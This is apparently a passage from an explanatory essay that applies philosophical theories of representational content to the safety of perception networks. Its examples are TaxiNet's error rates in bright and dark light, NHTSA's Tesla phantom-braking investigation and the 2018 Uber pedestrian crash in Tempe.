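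Geng and colleagues' method also seems to require a view on what the output means, since nobody can calculate an error without knowing what the network is supposed to estimate. But the guarantee would hold even if that view were wrong. Suppose a network outputs distances in feet and the engineers take them for metres. At a distance of 10 metres it outputs about 33, which they record as an error of 23. The error bounds become enormous, and so do the sets of positions that the car might reach. The car still stays within those sets as often as guaranteed, but they are so large that the guarantee is nearly useless.

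## An aircraft taxiing network in bright and dark conditions

A detection rate measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Watson and colleagues studied an example of this in TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet takes a colour image from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses both estimates to steer the aircraft back to the line. Unlike the figures in the example log, the published counts of TaxiNet's mistakes are real, and some are given separately for bright and dark images. We can therefore check whether a statistical theory of content would give an output a new meaning in dark conditions.

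### From test images to a perception model

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, sorted TaxiNet's estimates into classes. An aircraft is central if it is within 1.6 metres of the line, left or right of centre if it is up to 4.8 metres away, and far left or far right up to 8 metres. Its heading is straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and otherwise left or right, up to 35 degrees. They ran the network on 11,108 test images with known positions and headings, and counted how often each true class received each output. Engineers call such a table a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

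| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by the total for its row turns these counts into a perception model. For example, TaxiNet output "left" for 2,139 of the 7,035 images with a straight heading, so the model makes this mistake with a probability of 0.304. The position counts are converted the same way. Both tables, combined with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement, form a Markov chain. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns by more than 35 degrees, within a given number of steps.

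The aircraft starts on the centre line with a straight heading. In the first step, the controller turns it right with a probability of 0.27, nearly always because TaxiNet has wrongly output "left". The aircraft is then right of centre and heading right, and a second right turn would take it past the permitted angle. The probability of another mistake that causes this turn is 0.037, so the probability that the aircraft turns too far within two steps is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1 per cent.

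PRISM's results are exact for the Markov chain, but they apply to the aircraft only if the test images are representative and the distribution of images stays the same over time, as Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge. The model also treats mistakes about position and heading as independent. The team used another tool to compute confidence intervals that allow for sampling error, but could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. They also tried a guard that rejects an image if the activity of certain neurons matches a pattern associated with large errors. The guard passed 82.1 per cent of the images. Heading accuracy was 76 per cent on the images that passed, compared with 70 per cent on all images, and the computed probabilities of both failures fell.

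### What does "left" mean?

On one statistical theory, an output means the state that is most probable given the output, and on another it means the state that most reliably causes the output. The two theories give different results for the heading matrix. TaxiNet output "left" for 4,360 images. The aircraft was heading straight in 49 per cent of these and left in 46 per cent, so on the first theory the output means "straight". But TaxiNet output "left" for 95.7 per cent of the images with a left heading and only 30.4 per cent of those with a straight one, so on the second theory it means "left", as the engineers intended.

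The first theory's result is odd even by statistical standards. Before any output, the probability of a straight heading in this set of images is 63 per cent. The output "left" lowers it to 49 per cent and raises the probability of a left heading from 19 to 46 per cent. The theory therefore implies that "left" means a straight heading, even though the output is evidence against one, merely because straight headings were so common to begin with. If Boeing had supplied about 140 more photographs of aircraft heading left, and the network had done equally well on them, the output would have meant a left heading under this theory.

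### The same output in the dark

Watson and colleagues divided the test images into bright and dark ones and made a confusion matrix for each group. The images are evidently the same ones used in the 2023 study. In the nine cells where both the true and the estimated position are central, the bright and dark counts add up to 3,440, the figure in that study. Heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent on bright images and 53.87 per cent on dark ones.

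Position and heading combine to give 15 states, and the paper prints four of them. Each state is a pair of numbers, position first, so (0,1) means "central, heading left". The table below shows how often TaxiNet gave the output (0,1) for each printed state. The percentages are shares of the images in the printed part of the row, and the true rates may be lower because the other 11 columns are missing.

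| True state | Output (0,1), bright | Share of printed row | Output (0,1), dark | Share of printed row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0): central, straight | 44 | 4% | 621 | 54% |
| (0,1): central, heading left | 233 | 97% | 473 | 99% |
| (0,2): central, heading right | 1 | 0.4% | 23 | 8% |
| (1,0): left of centre, straight | 39 | 7% | 765 | 70% |

In bright light, the output means "central, heading left" under both theories. In the dark, the most probable state given the output becomes "left of centre, straight", with 765 images against 473, but the most reliable cause is still "central, heading left".

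Whatever the missing rows contain, the first theory won't give the output the meaning the engineers intended, because 765 is more than 473. But the rows could include a state with a higher count than 765, or one that causes the output more reliably than (0,1) does. The full heading matrix confirms that the two theories can give different results for this network, but it mixes bright and dark images. The excerpt is also too incomplete to establish TaxiNet's overall accuracy. TaxiNet correctly classified 39 per cent of the dark images in the excerpt's 16 cells, but the missing cells could raise or lower that figure.

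### Did the meaning change, or the accuracy?

If the first theory is right, darkness changed what the output means, so the 765 outputs for aircraft left of centre were correct and the 473 for aircraft that were central and heading left were mistakes. Engineers would say instead that the output means the same thing in any light and that TaxiNet is less accurate in the dark.

Their description is better, because comparing 91.25 per cent with 53.87 per cent makes sense only if the outputs mean the same in both conditions. A theory that reassigns each output to its most probable state always gives the network the best score any assignment could. For the output (0,1), it would raise the share of correct outputs in the printed dark rows from 25 to 41 per cent without any change to the network. It would also be of little help to anyone trying to fix the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for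 Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns that a shift in the data will significantly reduce a model's accuracy, and recommends adding training data, probably retraining the model, and updating the safety documents. Nobody adding dark images to TaxiNet's training data would label an aircraft that was left of centre and straight as "central, heading left".

The controller doesn't reinterpret the outputs in the dark either. But its behaviour doesn't settle the matter, because in the 2023 model it turns right both for "central, heading left" and for "left of centre, straight". TaxiNet's most common mistake in this column is therefore harmless, but the 621 mistakes about aircraft that were central and straight are harmful, since those aircraft should have carried straight on. Such overlaps are natural in steering. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback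 Systems* uses a benchmark with a smaller network, TinyTaxiNet, in which the steering command depends on a weighted sum of position and heading, so many different estimates produce the same command.

### What the theories would have to add

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) distinguish two kinds of shift. A new controller may change how often the aircraft is in each state, but the probability of each output in a given state stays the same. If the light changes, those probabilities change too. Either shift can change which state is most probable given an output, but only the second can change which state is the output's most reliable cause.

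The first theory would therefore match the engineers' interpretation only if it fixed how common the states are as well as the light. Pooling the images from both conditions isn't enough, because the output (0,1) then occurred 804 times for "left of centre, straight" and 706 times for "central, heading left". Taking bright light as the normal condition gives the right answer here, but it faces Fodor's objection that we judge which conditions are normal by what a device is for.

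The second theory gets (0,1) right but has trouble with (0,0), the output for "central, straight". In the dark, this output occurred in 44 per cent of the printed images of aircraft that were central and straight, and in 64 per cent of those that were central and heading right. Among the printed states, the most reliable cause is therefore "central, heading right". The first theory gives the intended answer, since 499 of these outputs came from aircraft that were central and straight and only 188 from aircraft heading right. The missing columns could reverse the order of the two rates, but nothing in the second theory rules out such a result.

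Eliasmith's requirement to take all conditions together would help. In the pooled images, the rates are 66 per cent for "central, straight" and 34 per cent for "central, heading right". However, the output's meaning now depends on how often the aircraft taxis in the dark. With the printed rates, "straight" would mean "right" if more than about 82 per cent of the images in each state were dark. The same network could then have the intended meaning in a daytime fleet but not at an airline that flew mostly at night. To avoid this, the theory would need a rule for which mix of conditions counts, perhaps the mix in the training data. Păsăreanu and colleagues had no access to TaxiNet's training data, so we can't check what that rule would imply. The engineers' label doesn't need such a rule because it doesn't depend on the frequencies.

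Scarbro and Mangal have a good use for the probability of a state given an output, but they don't treat it as the output's meaning. They design a "shield", a program that blocks actions that could violate safety. It starts from beliefs about the aircraft's state and updates them with each output by Bayes' rule. Suppose that in the dark, the shield gives a probability of 0.9 to "left of centre, straight" and 0.1 to "central, heading left", and TaxiNet then outputs (0,1). With the printed rates, the updated probability of "left of centre, straight" is

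(0.9 × 0.70) / (0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.86.

The shield should therefore still treat the aircraft as probably left of centre, although the output says otherwise. People make similar inferences about each other. If a friend who is always late texts that he will be there in five minutes, you may reasonably expect him in twenty, but "five" still means five. (Scarbro and Mangal's shield actually works with a range for each rate, and so with a whole set of possible beliefs.)

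### Combining guarantees for bright and dark

Watson and colleagues wanted a guarantee for an aircraft that passes through both conditions. They built a separate Markov chain for each and defined a scenario as a condition that lasts for a fixed time, here 20 steps. They summarised each scenario by a matrix A and a list b. A gives the probability of moving from each safe state to each other safe state by the end, and b gives the probability of failing from each starting state. Two scenarios in a row then have the summary

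(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second part adds the chance of failing in the first scenario to the chance of surviving it and failing in the second. In a small example from the paper with two safe states, an aircraft in the first state fails with probability 0.2, stays there with probability 0.6, and moves to the second state with probability 0.2. An aircraft in the second state fails with probability 0.1. Over two scenarios, an aircraft that starts in the first state therefore fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

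For TaxiNet, the worst-case probabilities of failure were as follows. Each starting condition has to hold with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Light in the two scenarios | Starts central and straight | Starts near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

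The last row uses a single model for all the images, as in the 2023 study, which in effect picks the lighting at random again at every step. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the resulting risk estimate is about ten times the risk in bright light and little more than half the risk in the dark, so it describes neither condition well. The risk is higher when darkness comes before bright light than when it comes after, presumably because the aircraft can enter the bright stretch badly placed.

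If nobody knows the order in advance, a further rule gives a bound for any sequence. One looks for a condition on the aircraft's starting state that limits the risk in each scenario to ε, and that still holds at the end of each scenario if the aircraft hasn't failed. The risk over k scenarios is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright light alone, the team found such a condition with ε = 0.01, so the risk over five scenarios is at most 5 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark, they found one with ε = 0.306, and the bound for five scenarios is 84 per cent, which is valid but not very reassuring. Watson and colleagues advise treating the high figures with caution because their models are very simplified. The rule also covers only sequences of the conditions for which they have data. It allows the light to change between scenarios, but it doesn't cover rain or a degree of dusk that neither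 set of images represents.

### Testing an old model in a new environment

If conditions arise that nobody planned for, engineers need to find out whether the old guarantee still applies. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) adapts a perception network for aircraft taxiing to output a set of states instead of one. The shield then permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. The output's content is disjunctive by design, but it is still false if the set omits the true state. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens, but a limit calculated from bright images would not be guaranteed to hold in the dark. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes measuring a quantity that describes the current conditions, such as traffic density, and generating artificial data to match. For an aircraft, that quantity might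 be brightness.

Peper and colleagues test the old perception model directly. They start with an interval model from the original environment and collect labelled data in the new one. For each state, they use Bayes' rule to find which output probabilities are plausible given the new data, then compute how much of that plausibility falls within the old intervals. If all of it does, the confidence for that state is 1. The median over all states is the confidence for the whole model. Wider intervals make it easier for a new environment to pass, but they lower the level of safety the verifier can guarantee.

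They tried the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In four sets of runs in the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then made ten new environments by adding a constant error to the estimates. The agent's success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the confidence was 0 in all ten.

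The method clearly recognised these changes, but they were large. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, where engineers would most need a test, because they couldn't establish whether the old model still applied. Their other experiment, with a simulated car that estimates its position from images, didn't include any changed environments.

The median is also a weak basis for a guarantee, since nearly half the states could have a confidence of 0 without affecting it. Even if each of the simulated agent's 576 states had a confidence of 0.78 and the states were independent, the chance that all of them were within their intervals would be practically zero. Peper and colleagues note that the lowest confidence among the states would be a more conservative measure, but they found it too sensitive to states with little data.

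Darkness affected TaxiNet's output much more in some aircraft states than in others. For central aircraft heading straight, the printed bright images suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the output (0,1) occurs between about 3.0 and 5.6 per cent of the time. In the dark, the share was 54 per cent, so the confidence for this state would be practically 0. For central aircraft heading left, the share of the same output rose only from 97 to 99 per cent. If most states had changed as little as this one, the median confidence could have stayed high while the controller kept turning straight-heading aircraft off the line.

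## Two road investigations: braking for nothing and braking too late

Researchers could count TaxiNet's mistakes because they knew where the aircraft was in every test image. When a car on a public road brakes for no apparent reason, investigators usually have only the driver's account and whatever data the manufacturer has kept. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to investigate hundreds of such accounts from Tesla owners.

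### Phantom braking

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the notice that opened investigation PE22002, reports 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners often called the problem "phantom braking". The agency closed the investigation, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026 with a summary also titled *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

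Typically, a car travelling at highway speed with cruise control or a more automated mode on lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, a following car that keeps its speed closes the gap by about 7 metres in that time, and by another 7 in each second that follows. But NHTSA identified no collisions, and judged that the loss of distance was too small to cause one.

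Many complaints mention sunny weather and shadows on the road, similar to the 100 firings at shadows in the example log, but these are drivers' accounts, and NHTSA did not establish that shadows caused the braking. A driver who feels the car brake and sees only a shadow ahead will naturally blame the shadow, and sunny roads nearly always have shadows. Drivers don't report the shadows they crossed without the car braking, so we can't calculate a firing rate like the log's one in five. NHTSA also noticed that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch, in mid-2021, from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The plastic bags in the log are invented, and the agency's summary doesn't mention any.

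Some drivers blamed oncoming traffic. In *NHTSA Complaint #11442803*, the owner of a nearly new Model 3 reported that it braked by itself, with a collision warning, when large vehicles came the other way. In *NHTSA Complaint #11452143*, a driver reported that the car slowed from 60 to under 25 mph as a tractor trailer approached in the opposite lane. If these drivers were right about the trigger, the car made a different kind of mistake. The oncoming vehicle was really there, so a symbol meaning "vehicle" would have been true, but one meaning "obstacle in the car's path" would have been false. Alternatively, the detector may have located the vehicle correctly, and another part of the software wrongly predicted that it would cross into the car's lane.

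In February and March 2022, Tesla released firmware updates to the parts of its software that affect unexpected deceleration. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), which relies on Reuters, reports that NHTSA thought the updates had worked. In its own summary, the agency describes the updates and the decline but does not claim that one caused the other.

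The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how often cars brake for nothing. NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation. Some owners may have got used to the problem and stopped reporting it. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

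### Did the update correct errors or change a meaning?

Suppose the updates did make a detector fire at fewer shadows. An engineer would say that Tesla had corrected the detector's errors and that its symbol had always meant "obstacle". But on some causal theories, the symbol had a broader meaning until the updates narrowed it.

We can compare the theories by applying an invented update to the example log. The update cuts firings at shadows from 100 to 10 and firings at bags from 60 to 6, and leaves the 950 firings at obstacles unchanged. The table covers only contents on the road, so it omits the image pattern.

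| What determines the content | Content before | False firings before | Content after | False firings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers' label | Obstacle | 160 | Obstacle | 16 |
| Dretske's certainty, without a training period | Obstacle or shadow or bag | 0 | Obstacle or shadow or bag | 0 |
| Highest correlation | Obstacle or bag | 100 | Obstacle | 16 |
| Highest probability of the symbol given the content | Car | 512 | Car | 368 |

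Under Dretske's certainty requirement, the update neither corrects an error nor changes the symbol's meaning, because a few shadows and bags still trigger the symbol. If the update had stopped all of them from triggering it, the content would have narrowed to "obstacle", but there would still have been no errors to correct. Even one remaining firing at a shadow preserves the old content, so if any of the three incidents in 2026 involved a shadow, and the car's software worked like the example detector, four years of improvement would not have changed what the symbol meant.

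On the correlational theory, bags stop being part of the content once the detector fires at few enough of them, so the 60 firings at bags before the update were correct and the 6 after it are errors. Fodor's theory gives the same content as the engineers' label if shadows trigger the symbol only because obstacles do. The update can't establish this, because it resembles only one of the two retraining tests. The other would require an update that stops a car from responding to obstacles, which no manufacturer will release.

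The label gives the most sensible description of the update, but NHTSA didn't need it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) defines the alleged defect as braking "with no imminent collision hazard present". This definition refers to the road and the brakes, not to a symbol. The agency also asked Tesla for more details about 148 clips that an earlier analysis had classed as false positive slowdowns. Someone can class a clip this way just by comparing what the car did with what was in front of it.

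For each reported incident, the agency also asked which target the car had detected. The answer might show whether the software had registered a vehicle, some other object or nothing. But in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its response secret permanently, because they reveal how its software works. The public file doesn't show which internal symbols occurred before the cars braked, or how the updates affected those symbols.

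The updates may not have changed the detector. Tesla's engineers could have changed only the controller, for instance by making it wait for further evidence before braking. The same things on the road would then still trigger the symbol, so a theory based only on the symbol's causes would imply that its meaning had stayed the same, even if the needless braking had stopped. A few years earlier, Uber had built such a delay into its test cars.

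### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, uses the car's records to reconstruct what the software did (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). Uber had changed much of this software before the end of 2018, so the crash is evidence about an early design, not about cars now on the road.

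The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. It could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

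| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
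| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from its class, which suggested where it was likely to be going. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. But whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but each change of class erased the evidence that she was moving sideways. The design also didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. The system could still have predicted such a crossing from her speed and direction if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

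If all these classes had been merged into one symbol meaning "something is there", that symbol would have been true from the first detection onwards. In that sense the system did detect her. The changes of class mattered because the rest of the software treated each class differently. The engineers used "other" for unknown objects, and it is hard to call that label false of a woman the system had failed to recognise. But the path-prediction software treated anything in this class as stationary, and she was moving.

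For the braking detector, the engineers' label and the controller's use of the symbol fit together fairly well. Here they give the symbol different contents. If the label determines the content, "other" was true and the error was in the prediction. If use determines it, "other" meant something like "stationary object" and was itself false. The repair is the same in either case. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks.

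### A one-second delay against false alarms

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. An emergency meant that avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The system then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make a car manoeuvre violently for no reason.

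The car was travelling at 43 mph at that moment, so it would cover about 19 metres during a one-second delay. If Uber's software had been able to tell false emergencies from real ones, it could have ignored the false ones and braked at once for the real ones. Because it couldn't, it waited in both cases, so a measure against unnecessary braking also delayed braking for a person.

After that second, another rule applied. If the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. So it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

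Without the delay, the car would probably still have hit her. The recorded speeds imply that it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. By a rough calculation, if it had braked at once as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph, because the limits let the braking build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. The system had lost more time in the four seconds before the delay, while it was reclassifying her.

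The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms, but it objected to combining this delay with the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars were likely to interfere with each other. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

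### The cost of each mistake

Whether a delay or a higher threshold is worth having depends on how likely an obstacle is and how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability of an obstacle given everything the system has measured, M the cost of failing to brake for one, and F the cost of braking for nothing. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not braking has an expected cost of pM. The car should therefore brake when

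p > F / (F + M).

If a missed obstacle is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1 per cent. If it brakes when the probability is 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 stops will be needless, but braking will be the right decision each time. Most of a detector's firings could therefore be false by the engineers' label, even in a sensibly designed car.

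M and F depend on what else can prevent a crash. Uber's delay made some sense if the operator was watching the road, because she could then brake when the software didn't, and M would be small. But she had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone had been streaming a television show, so M was much larger than the design allowed for. In the Tesla complaints, drivers kept F low by pressing the accelerator, but F would have been higher if a lorry had been close behind.

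Better perception can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which changing the threshold or the delay usually can't. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and found that it would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The company gradually removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But this was its own assessment, and by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car has more time to identify what is ahead.

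Tesla has since faced an investigation into the opposite mistake. According to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Reuters, NHTSA moved an inquiry into about 3.2 million cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system to the stage that usually precedes a recall. The agency is examining how the camera-based system performs in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In several, the car had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

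Nothing connects these crashes with the 2022 updates, but the fall in phantom-braking reports doesn't rule out a connection. Those reports cover only needless braking, so their number would have fallen in the same way if the updates had also made the cars slower to brake for real vehicles.
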